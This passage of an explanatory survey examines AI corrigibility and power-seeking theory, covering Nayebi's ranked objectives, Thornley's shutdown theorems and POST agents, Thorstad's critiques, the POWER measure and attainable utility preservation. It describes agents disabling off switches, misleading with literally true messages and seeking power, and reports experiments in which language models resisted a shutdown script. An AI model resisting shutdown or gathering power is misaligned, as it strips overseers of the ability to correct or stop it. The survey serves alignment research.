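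In a partially observable version by Garber and colleagues, the robot and the person each see things the other does not. A robot with evidence the person lacks may do better by acting without waiting. Giving the person more information can even make the robot less likely to wait.

### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi wants an agent that waits whatever it believes about the value of its action. The setting is the partially observable game, with the addition that the agent can send messages. In each round the agent receives a weighted sum of five scores:

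1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for the person's decision, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** 0 if the agent leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, and as low as −1 if it does not.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if every message is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** 0 if the agent leaves a chosen list of other things unaffected, such as the power supply, and as low as −1 if it does not.
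5. **The task:** any value from −B to B.

Because every score has a limited range, a large enough weight on one objective can exceed everything that the objectives below it could contribute. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights, in decreasing order, and c is the size of the smallest possible loss on low impact, the conditions are

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅ and α₄ > (2B/c)α₅.

If B is 10 and c is 1, weights of 100, 50, 40, 30 and 1 satisfy all three.

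Suppose that people are about to switch the agent off halfway through a task worth 10. The agent can disable the switch and finish, or it can wait, in which case they switch it off:

| | Disable the switch and finish | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | −1 | +1 |
| Switch access | −1 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | +1 | +1 |
| Low impact | −1 | 0 |
| Task | 10 | 0 |
| Total with equal weights | 8 | 2 |
| Total with weights of 100, 50, 40, 30 and 1 | −130 | 140 |

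With equal weights the agent disables the switch, and with the ranked weights it waits.

Nayebi's single-round theorem states that an agent maximising the ranked sum always waits, leaves the switch alone, sends only true messages, keeps its impact to a minimum, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds whatever the person knows and however often they decide wrongly. However, the game's rules guarantee shutdown when the person asks for it, so the theorem proves that the agent waits for the instruction but assumes that the instruction works.

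The protection also depends on the limit B. If the task could be worth 1,000, disabling the switch would score 860 and the agent would do it. Under a strict ranking, no task would be valuable enough to justify disabling the switch, but a weighted sum behaves like a ranking only while the scores stay within their limits. Finer measurements also require larger weights. If the smallest possible loss on low impact is 0.01, the weight on low impact must exceed 2,000.

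Nayebi also proves that no agent maximising a single stream of rewards can be corrigible in every environment. Some environments contain an action that replaces all future rewards with a number higher than any the agent could otherwise earn, and the agent will take it. The same proof applies to the five weighted scores, because they add up to a single reward in each round. Nayebi's guarantees still hold because they assume a fixed limit on every round's reward, which excludes such an action.

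### What the scores leave undefined

As the definition is printed, the score for switch access is always 0. The paper counts the switch as working if waiting and then receiving an "off" instruction leads to a shutdown state, but it defines shutdown states to include every state that results from waiting and receiving that instruction. A switch with its wires cut would therefore count as working. The single-round theorem still holds because deference alone makes the agent wait, but a proof that a system preserves switch access in this sense would be vacuous.

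The truthfulness score requires a formal language in which every sentence is either true or false, given the state of the world and what the agent has observed. The agent does not see the whole state, so it may not know which of its sentences are true. Suppose it is 99% sure that a bridge is safe, and people will approve a repair job only if it says so. The job is worth 10 if the bridge is safe and −10 if it is not. With the weights above, saying "the bridge is safe" scores 149 on average and silence scores 140, so the agent says it. One time in a hundred the statement is false, contrary to the theorem that all the agent's messages are true. The proof replaces every false sentence with a true one, which the agent can do only if it knows which sentences are false.

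Requiring only literal truth also permits much of what earlier definitions count as deception, such as hiding a serious fact among minor ones. Nayebi accepts that a true message can omit crucial information, and relies on the low-impact score to deal with this. But that score measures only changes in the things on its list, so it will not count a person's mistaken belief unless someone adds beliefs to the list.

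The list is another outside input. If it includes anything the task would change, the agent may score higher when people refuse the task, because with the weights above, a full loss on low impact subtracts 30 and the task adds at most 10. The agent then has a reason to choose true messages that discourage people from accepting the task.

Some readers have asked whether an objective this basic should also forbid killing everyone. If designers added human survival to the low-impact list, it would rank below truthfulness, so an agent forced to choose would let people die rather than lie. They could instead put survival alongside switch access, which is itself a low-impact score with one item on its list.

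Another objection is that an agent that maximises expected values in strict order may never get to the task, because some action will nearly always slightly raise the expected score on a higher objective. For example, it could keep rechecking the off switch. The reply is that the four safety scores test only the current step, so the agent earns full marks for deference by waiting and has no reason to plan for more of it. Critics accept this in theory, but doubt that anyone can train an AI to consider only the current step for four objectives while planning ahead for the fifth, the task itself.

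### Many rounds and imperfect learning

Nayebi extends the guarantee to an agent that acts for T rounds and can create subagents, assuming that every subagent inherits the same five objectives. The agent learns its objectives with an error of at most ε_model in any round, and its plan falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl in total. The theorem limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has a high impact to

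(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹),

where γ is the discount factor and C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are wider.

The limit is proportional to the errors, but its last factor grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With a γ of 0.05, that factor is 21 for two rounds and 168,421 for five.

A γ that low is close to what the theorem requires. The agent must lose more from a violation now than it could gain in all later rounds, so the gaps between the weights must be large compared with the discounted future rewards. According to the paper's appendix, larger weights alone can achieve this if γ is below 1/3 (when c is 1). But raising the weight on low impact requires raising the three weights above it, which also increases the rewards the agent can get later. Counting all four weights, γ must be below 1/9, so a reward in the next round counts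 for less than a ninth of the same reward now. For higher values of γ, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards but does not work out how.

The many-round theorem also guarantees that the person benefits, provided that their expected result in every round without a violation is at least B. Since no result can exceed B, every such round would have to be perfect, and the formula then allows no error.

It also bounds gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent commits no violation, the probability that the measure ever rises above λ over T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For ten rounds and a λ of 0.9, this upper bound is 96%, which gives little assurance.

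These problems do not affect the single-round argument about waiting. But the multi-round guarantee, which is the one that matters for an autonomous agent, currently covers only extremely short-sighted agents with very small errors.

### Deciding whether any agent is safe

A hacker or a modification could replace the five objectives, so Nayebi also asks whether an algorithm could examine any agent and decide whether it will ever violate corrigibility. No algorithm can do this for every agent. Given any computer program, we can build an agent that runs it and disables its own off switch if the program finishes. An algorithm that could judge every such agent could also determine which programs eventually finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. This result does not rule out proving that a particular agent is safe.

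Nayebi proposes checking a limited number of steps instead, by running the agent many times and counting violations. Under this test's definition, an agent is safe only if the probability of a violation is zero. But the checker adds random noise to protect private data, and passes any agent whose measured violation rate is below 25%. An agent that disables its off switch in 1% of runs would almost always pass.

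### Why ordinary preferences cause trouble

An agent with ranked objectives still has preferences about nearly everything. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley asks which assumptions about preferences make an agent interfere with its shutdown button. As in the 2015 requirements, the agent should obey the button, leave it alone and still do its task well. Three theorems show how hard it is to meet these requirements together.

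One theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely, where its choice affects nothing else. If the agent prefers that nobody press the button, it will try to prevent a press, and if it prefers a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that it has no objection to interference in itself.

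Another theorem shows how common such preferences are. It assumes completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Any improvement to one option breaks an exact tie. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts for us, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

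The last theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to avoid shutdown. A useful agent must be patient enough to accept less now for more later, such as finding 101 facts tomorrow instead of 50 today. Suppose it is also indifferent between finding 50 facts and then shutting down, and finding 50 facts, wasting a day and then shutting down. By transitivity, it will give up 50 facts today to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more.

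Designers could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable, since the agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference that appeared in training. It could still hide its behaviour, mislead people or build a decoy button. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent when an unusually good opportunity arises.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

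Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops the requirement that preferences be complete. The agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). This lack of preference differs from exact indifference, which a small improvement to either option would turn into a preference. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music will usually still be undecided if the law firm offers an extra $10 a year. Similarly, a POST agent can prefer five facts to four in both short and long runs, yet have no preference between any short run and any long one.

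Thornley argues that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of every length and change only the probabilities. Whether a POST agent resists then depends on whether it will give up resources to change those probabilities. This is his reply to the objection that an agent with no preference picks at random, and so would resist shutdown half the time.

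To argue that it won't, Thornley describes an ice cream shop that chooses your flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you will not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Given this principle, a POST agent is neutral, meaning that it never pays a cost merely to make one length more likely than another. In this example, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

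| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short run | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips in a short run | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of a long run | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips in a long run | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two options separately at each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at both lengths, so the neutral agent allows it.

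Thornley proves that such an agent never resists when resisting would leave it worse off in this sense, provided that it never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. Resisting almost always takes time or energy that the agent could have used to pursue its goal, so it should nearly always leave the agent worse off.

The agent might still block the shutdown button as a side effect of other work, for example by building a factory over it. Thornley considers this a minor problem, because the agent is not trying to block it and people can install several buttons.

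A harder exception arises when surviving would be evidence of something else, such as the agent's power. Suppose that if an agent resisted shutdown and survived, it would learn that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in a long run instead of 2. Resisting is worse in a short run and better in a long one, so neutrality does not determine whether the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting, and its chance of a long run would rise only from 10% to 10.01%.

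A similar effect can make a neutral agent seek shutdown. The device that defeated the 2015 compensation presses the button whenever the task fails. If the task is worth 10 and fails half the time, long runs average 10 with the device, because only successes continue, and 5 without it. A short run is worth 0 either way. If building the device takes no resources, a neutral agent will build it. Thornley expects seeking shutdown to have a downside for the agent in almost all situations, but the comparison at each length leaves out the downside of this device, because the failures it cuts short no longer lower the average for long runs.

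Neutrality alone is too weak to guide useful work. For example, it doesn't settle the choice between earning a user $1 now and earning $3 later if the agent is still running. With a few more conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, in which the agent adds up an option's expected utility at each possible trajectory length and ignores how likely each length is. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting for the $3 scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

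But under this rule, the agent also resists shutdown in the case where surviving reveals power, because allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10. The defence then depends entirely on the claim that the agent would resist only feebly.

### Is it safe to give up completeness?

Wentworth and Lorell object that agents with incomplete preferences end up with results worse by their own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and has no preference between either of them and B. It might swap A+ for B, then B for A, and finish with something it likes less than what it started with. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems to show that such agents can avoid this loss by taking their earlier choices into account, so that an agent that has given up A+ refuses A.

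Critics of this answer worry that, because each choice restricts later ones, the agent may eventually act as though its preferences were complete. Commenters on *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem* call this "trammelling". An agent might, for example, settle on a plan in which nobody presses its button and then protect that plan, which is what the proposal was meant to prevent. Whether this happens depends on which choices the agent faces and how it treats its past choices.

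Neutrality also has to come from training. *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, an earlier statement of the proposal, suggests lowering the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, trained agents this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collect coins and can press a button to extend the run. The agents learned to choose each length almost equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible at each length. These tests support the argument that neutral agents allow shutdown only indirectly, because the agents chose directly between lengths, while the argument concerns choices between probabilities of different lengths.

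### A narrower shutdown problem

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a 2026 paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, questions how much of this is necessary. Thorstad's concern is the argument that AI threatens human existence because people could not shut down a dangerous system. For that argument, an agent need not accept shutdown in every situation. It needs to:

- shut down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe;
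- not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances;
- otherwise pursue its goals competently.

This version leaves out the ban on causing a shutdown.

Thorstad argues that the theorem linking preferences to interference does not show that the narrower problem is hard. A dog would like to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when its owner says so. It prefers eating to not eating, but the order reverses that preference. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may change its mind when people ask it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, as in the off-switch game. An agent that respects people's wishes would also distinguish ignoring a request from acting when nobody has made one.

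A defender of the stricter problem can reply that the theorem also applies after the request, because it uses whatever the agent believes and prefers at that moment. An agent that still wants to continue will therefore still interfere. An agent that cares only about paperclips, for example, may learn from the request that people expect a disaster without minding the disaster. Thorstad accepts that such agents might exist, but says that anyone who relies on the theorem has to argue that they are likely. An AI that does not always do what people want is still far from one that ignores an urgent warning of catastrophe.

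Experimental evidence on shutdown resistance is mixed. In a study Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models, all from 2025, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and notes that continuing a maths test harms nobody.

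*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests more realistic situations than earlier work. It inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and lets each agent check that the request is genuine. Agents' stated reasons for not complying include putting the task first. This suggests that unclear instructions don't fully explain noncompliance, though the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

Thorstad also objects to how much neutral agents give up. Suppose a short game offers one coin, and pressing a button extends the game and offers 100. An ordinary agent presses the button, while one trained to choose both lengths equally often collects about 50 coins on average, and the loss grows with the number of coins in the longer game. Thorstad compares neutral agents to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they will be richer for it whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores how not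 paying affects the chance of going to jail.

Thornley anticipated this comparison. The tax dodger's reasoning fails because the dodger prefers freedom to jail, but a neutral agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. That answers the charge of irrationality, but the user may still want the 100 coins. A defender can reply that an agent willing to extend its own run whenever it gains by doing so is the danger, and that people can give it more time themselves.

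The narrower problem is also harder to use as a specification because it applies only when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. A proof would therefore need a formal definition of catastrophe and a way to recognise one in advance. People may also want to stop a system because they are unsure whether it is dangerous. The stricter requirement covers that case, and it needs definitions only of the button, shutdown and interference with either.

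## Power-seeking as keeping many goals achievable: the POWER measure

An agent that resists shutdown is trying to keep its ability to act, and many researchers expect AI agents to seek other forms of power for the same reason. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that survival, resources and information help with almost any goal, so capable agents would tend to pursue them whatever they ultimately wanted. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Testing it mathematically requires a definition of power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and formalizes this as a measure called POWER.

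### From average value to POWER

The measure applies to a Markov decision process, like the one for the patient's daily treatment. Here a goal is a reward function, which gives each state a reward. A state's best achievable value for a goal is its value under the best policy for that goal. Turner and colleagues average this value over a probability distribution of goals.

Suppose a robot at a junction can enter a closet, where it switches off for good, or a workshop with two benches, where it can stay put or switch benches. At each step, the robot earns the reward of the place it is in. The rewards are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning the same reward forever is worth ten times that reward. The closet's reward averages 1/2, so its average value is 5. At a bench, the robot earns that bench's reward now and the higher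 of the two benches' rewards from the next step on. The higher reward averages 2/3, so the average value is 0.5 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5.

This average has two flaws as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and it grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues subtract the present reward and rescale the rest:

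POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward of state s, V\*(s) is its best achievable value, and E is the average over reward functions. The closet has a POWER of (0.1/0.9) × (5 − 0.5) = 1/2, and a bench has (0.1/0.9) × (6.5 − 0.5) = 2/3. In general, a choice among k lasting outcomes one step away has a POWER of k/(k + 1), the average of the highest of k random rewards. If the robot could visit the second bench but always had to return to the first at the next step, the first bench's POWER would be only 0.59.

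One action seeks power compared with another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. Entering the two-bench workshop therefore seeks power compared with entering the closet. An action with an even chance of leading to the closet or to a room with three benches has an expected POWER of (1/2 + 3/4)/2 = 0.625, so it seeks power compared with entering the closet but not compared with entering the workshop.

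An older measure, empowerment, is the largest number of bits that an agent's actions can determine about the state a fixed number of steps later. If the agent can reliably reach any of four states by then, its empowerment is 2 bits. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose the number of steps, and they describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even.

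### Why most goals favour more options

Suppose the closet and the two benches have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. In two of the six possible orders the closet has the 10, and the robot does best to switch itself off. In the other four it does best to enter the workshop.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the closet the best choice, swapping the closet's reward with a bench's makes the workshop the best choice. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so the workshop is the best choice under at least as many of the permuted reward functions as the closet is.

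Turner and colleagues prove this for any starting distribution of reward functions. Permuting which states get which rewards produces different versions of that distribution, and "most" means that at least as many of these versions favour the side with more options as favour the other side. One side has more options if relabelling some states turns every future available on the other side into one available on this side. The result also requires that the agent have no other way to reach either side.

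That matching is hard to achieve exactly because it includes how long each path takes. For an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, the theorem requires matching only the patterns in which the agent can remain forever. Turner and colleagues apply this version to Pac-Man. Going left into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions leave open thousands of patterns in which the agent can remain. For most reward functions, the best policy avoids the ghost, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's scoring.

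Shutdown has low POWER for the same reason. The usual model represents it as a state the agent can never leave, so it has only one possible future. Its permanence lowers POWER more than its inactivity does. If the robot switched off for one step and always restarted at a bench, being off would have a POWER of about 0.665 with a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 0.667 at the bench.

The optimal action also may not be the one that leads to more POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first state gives access to every lasting outcome available from the second, plus one more. But the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because going through the first state is a detour unless the extra outcome is the best one.

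### Agents that do not maximise, and goals learned in training

The original theorems cover only optimal policies in fully observable environments. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the policies need not be optimal. They consider any decision rule that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a reward function. The rule is retargetable from outcome A to a set of outcomes B if every setting that leads to A can be permuted into one that leads to B. If n different permutations do this without producing the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

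For example, a rule might take a number from 1 to 6 and send Pac-Man into the ghost only when the number is 1. The rule doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always chooses the ghost, because that rule isn't retargetable.

The result also depends on what the settings attach rewards to. Suppose a player has five possible first moves, and only climbing down a ladder avoids death. If each setting attaches rewards to the moves themselves, four times as many settings favour one of the other four moves as favour climbing down, so most settings lead to death. If the settings attach rewards to later outcomes instead, most lead to survival.

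Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. By contrast, DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, fails to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge whatever items the designers reward, so changing the reward cannot direct it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that training does not necessarily produce an agent that aims to maximise its reward.

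In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study which goal an agent acquires. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. An agent trained on a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level may have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end, since its behaviour in training is consistent with both goals.

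They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. They prove that if it could reach and keep returning to n states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when n is 9. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the rewards of those n states repeatedly. If shutdown is the best choice, its reward must therefore be higher than the reward of any of those states, and swapping the shutdown reward with one of them makes continuing better.

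The theorem assumes that:

- the agent learns a goal, and training picks it at random from the compatible set;
- there are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative;
- the agent discounts the future only slightly;
- the agent cannot reach any state from its training in the new situation.

The shutdown state is also new, so training doesn't constrain the rewards that decide the choice. The result is the earlier counting argument applied to the rewards that training left undetermined. It doesn't cover an agent that has practised shutting down in training, unless the agent treats the new shutdown as something different.

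The assumption that goals are chosen at random is also doubtful. The great majority of functions that fit a set of training examples fail on new ones, but trained neural networks often succeed. So the number of goals of each kind that fit the training data is weak evidence about which kind training will produce.

### Do the theorems show that AI would disempower people?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support the conclusion that makes people worry. Thorstad distinguishes three claims:

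- Some things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for existential risk depends on the claim Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

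Thorstad first objects that Turner and colleagues' results are about avoiding shutdown. Those results would explain why an agent that already wants to disempower people is hard to stop, but not why it would want to disempower them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense. An agent can also seek POWER to benefit humanity.

Another objection imagines that, instead of one shutdown state, the robot can enter Dreamland, a large network of states that it can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender can accept this, in which case designers could make AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland. Or the defender can say that a sensible agent would value the states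 alike because they are nearly the same, but this undermines the counting of states that made shutdown look unattractive.

Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about an actual agent by permuting its goals. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her could in principle have had the opposite values. Giving that person the options of blackmail and murder as well increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but does not make them more likely to commit one. Similarly, a trained AI system's values depend on its training, which the theorem does not take into account.

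Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the strongest defence of the underlying idea, responding to earlier work by Thorstad and by Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility over final outcomes. Their goals are unknown, except that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. An agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

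Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can give any one of them a probability of 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. With more computing power, it could give its chosen outcome 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes would prefer to have the computing power. Tarsney proves that this holds whenever the new range of achievable probabilities completely surrounds the old one, and adds that such agents would accept some loss or risk to gain the wider range.

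This avoids Thorstad's objection about permutations in such cases, because the preference holds for almost every goal. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney expects the result to be most informative about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most such agents would be tempted by this power unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world of many competing powers, the result might be of little help in predicting what an agent would do.

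Tarsney does not claim to establish catastrophic goal pursuit. One agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict is more likely between agents who want different things and will not defer to one another. Tarsney also leaves open whether real AI systems will have goals that resemble random ones. The defence therefore supports a tendency to value power when nothing is known about an agent's goals. Thorstad is right that anyone predicting a catastrophe still needs evidence about the goals that training produces.

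### A limit on POWER as a specification

A proof that a system never enters a state with POWER above, say, 0.7 would need a model of the environment, and the result would depend on how that model divides the world into states.

The robot's closet might have three shelves where the robot could switch off. If the model records them as one state, the closet has a POWER of 1/2. If it records them as three states and the robot can choose between them, the POWER before the choice is 3/4. The robot has no more useful control than before, but going to the closet now breaks the limit, while entering the workshop does not. Conversely, a model that recorded everything a system could do with an electricity grid as the single state "grid running" would hide real control, because it would give control of the grid a POWER of 1/2.

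A distribution that always gives the three shelves the same reward brings the POWER back to 1/2. But someone then has to decide which differences between outcomes matter, so the distribution becomes an outside input.

A case from Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals shows how much depends on the distribution. There are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. The average best achievable reward, which is their POWER when the outcomes last forever and are one step away, is:

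| Distribution of rewards | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Independent, uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent satisfied by most outcomes wants protection from the worst one, while an agent satisfied by few wants a better chance of the best. None of the three distributions favours a particular outcome, so permuting the rewards does not determine which option gives more power.

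With independent uniform rewards, POWER also barely changes once an agent has many options. Going from one lasting outcome to two raises it by 0.17, while going from a thousand to a million raises it by 0.001. A limit on increases in POWER would therefore be least sensitive for the systems that already have the most control. In a model with only three states, no state can have a POWER above 3/4, so a proof that the system stays at or below 3/4 would be vacuous.

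POWER also assumes that the agent will find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that one possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. By the same reasoning, a chatbot might have high POWER because some sequence of words would persuade its operators to do anything, even if it doesn't know those words. Turner and colleagues define another version based on the policies an agent actually knows how to find. Under that definition, an agent's power grows as it learns, so a proof about today's system would not cover the same system after more training.

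POWER does not distinguish authorised from unauthorised control. An AI system that an operator has put in charge of a grid and one that has stolen the password can be in the same state, with the same POWER. A designer could record permission as part of the state, but POWER would still measure only the futures available from that state, not whether anyone had agreed to them.

The definition compares actions only by where they lead, regardless of the system's motive. A robot that ends up in the workshop by turning at random has taken a power-seeking action. A failed attempt to steal the password may not count as power-seeking if it was unlikely to succeed. To detect a motive, testers could use the test of intention for deception and check whether the system still takes the action when it would have the extra control anyway.

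### Penalising changes in what an agent could achieve

Attainable utility preservation replaces an absolute limit with a comparison. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed it to stop an agent with a badly specified goal from doing irreversible damage. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, and the agent learns how well it could achieve each of them after any action. For each action a in state s, its reward becomes

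R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where Qᵢ is the best achievable value for auxiliary goal i after the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, worth 12 and 8 to it if it does nothing, for a total of 20. Acquiring extra servers would raise them to 16 and 12, a change of 8, or 0.4 of the total. Breaking some equipment would lower them to 10 and 4, a change of 6, or 0.3 of the total. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is about 0.27 for acquiring the servers and 0.20 for breaking the equipment.

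The method penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. Hiding from them would preserve that ability, which counts as a gain compared with doing nothing.

In tests on small grid worlds, the auxiliary goals were random reward functions that carried no information about what the designers wanted. Five of these functions were enough to discourage side effects that nobody had specified. This suggests that the ability to achieve one goal is often linked to the ability to achieve others, which is also the intuition behind POWER.

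The basic version failed the off-switch test. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch, and the value of doing nothing is calculated as if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Since the agent could wait one step and disable the switch at the next, waiting looked almost as good as disabling it at once. For an auxiliary goal that rewards staying on, with a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch at once was 1 instead of 250. Comparing the action with several steps of inaction restores the large penalty, but requires a model that can predict their effects.

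This method addresses some of the problems with a limit on POWER. A list of auxiliary goals is easier to inspect than a distribution over every possible reward function, and if none of the goals rewards the choice of shelf, dividing the closet into three states changes nothing. Random goals lose this second advantage because they can reward each shelf differently. The comparison with doing nothing also roughly separates control the agent gains by acting from control it would have gained anyway. If an operator would hand over the password whatever the agent did, the agent isn't penalized for receiving it. But the penalty is the same for asking permission and receiving the password as for stealing it, if both leave the agent equally able to pursue the auxiliary goals.

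As with the definitions of harm, the designer must choose a default, which here is doing nothing. A large enough task reward will outweigh the penalty. If the extra servers add 1 to the agent's reward, it will acquire them unless λ is above 2.5. But in the grid worlds where reaching the goal ended the episode, an agent with λ above 1 never finished, because ending the episode removed its ability to pursue any of the auxiliary goals. The penalty also covers only what the agent itself could achieve, so an action that takes control away from people is not penalized if it leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged.

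## Power-seeking as a loss of human power

POWER and attainable utility preservation measure only what an AI can achieve, so some researchers instead measure what people can still do, and want an AI to preserve or increase that ability.

### Empowerment in bits

The oldest such measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Applied to people, it measures how much a person's actions can determine later states of the world. A reliable two-position switch gives a person 1 bit of empowerment. If the switch does the opposite of what the person intended one time in ten, it gives 0.53 bits, and if it responds at random, it gives none.

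The measure does not depend on what the outcomes are. A choice among four colours of mug gives a hospital patient 2 bits of empowerment, while a choice between having an operation and refusing it gives 1 bit. If an AI could offer only one of these choices and had to maximise the patient's empowerment, it would offer the choice of mugs.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power through goals. Their AI does not try to learn what a person wants. It considers a wide set of goals that the person might have, each of which is a set of states that would satisfy the person. It then calculates the person's power in four steps:

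1. For each goal, it predicts how the person would act if they had that goal. The prediction mixes habit, which reflects social norms, with deliberate but imperfect choice. The person has fixed expectations about other people, and expects the AI to take the worst action that it has not ruled out by a commitment.
2. It calculates V, the person's chance of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. This step uses the predicted behaviour and what the AI will actually do.
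3. It raises each V to the power ζ, a number greater than 1, and adds up the results for all the goals.
4. It takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

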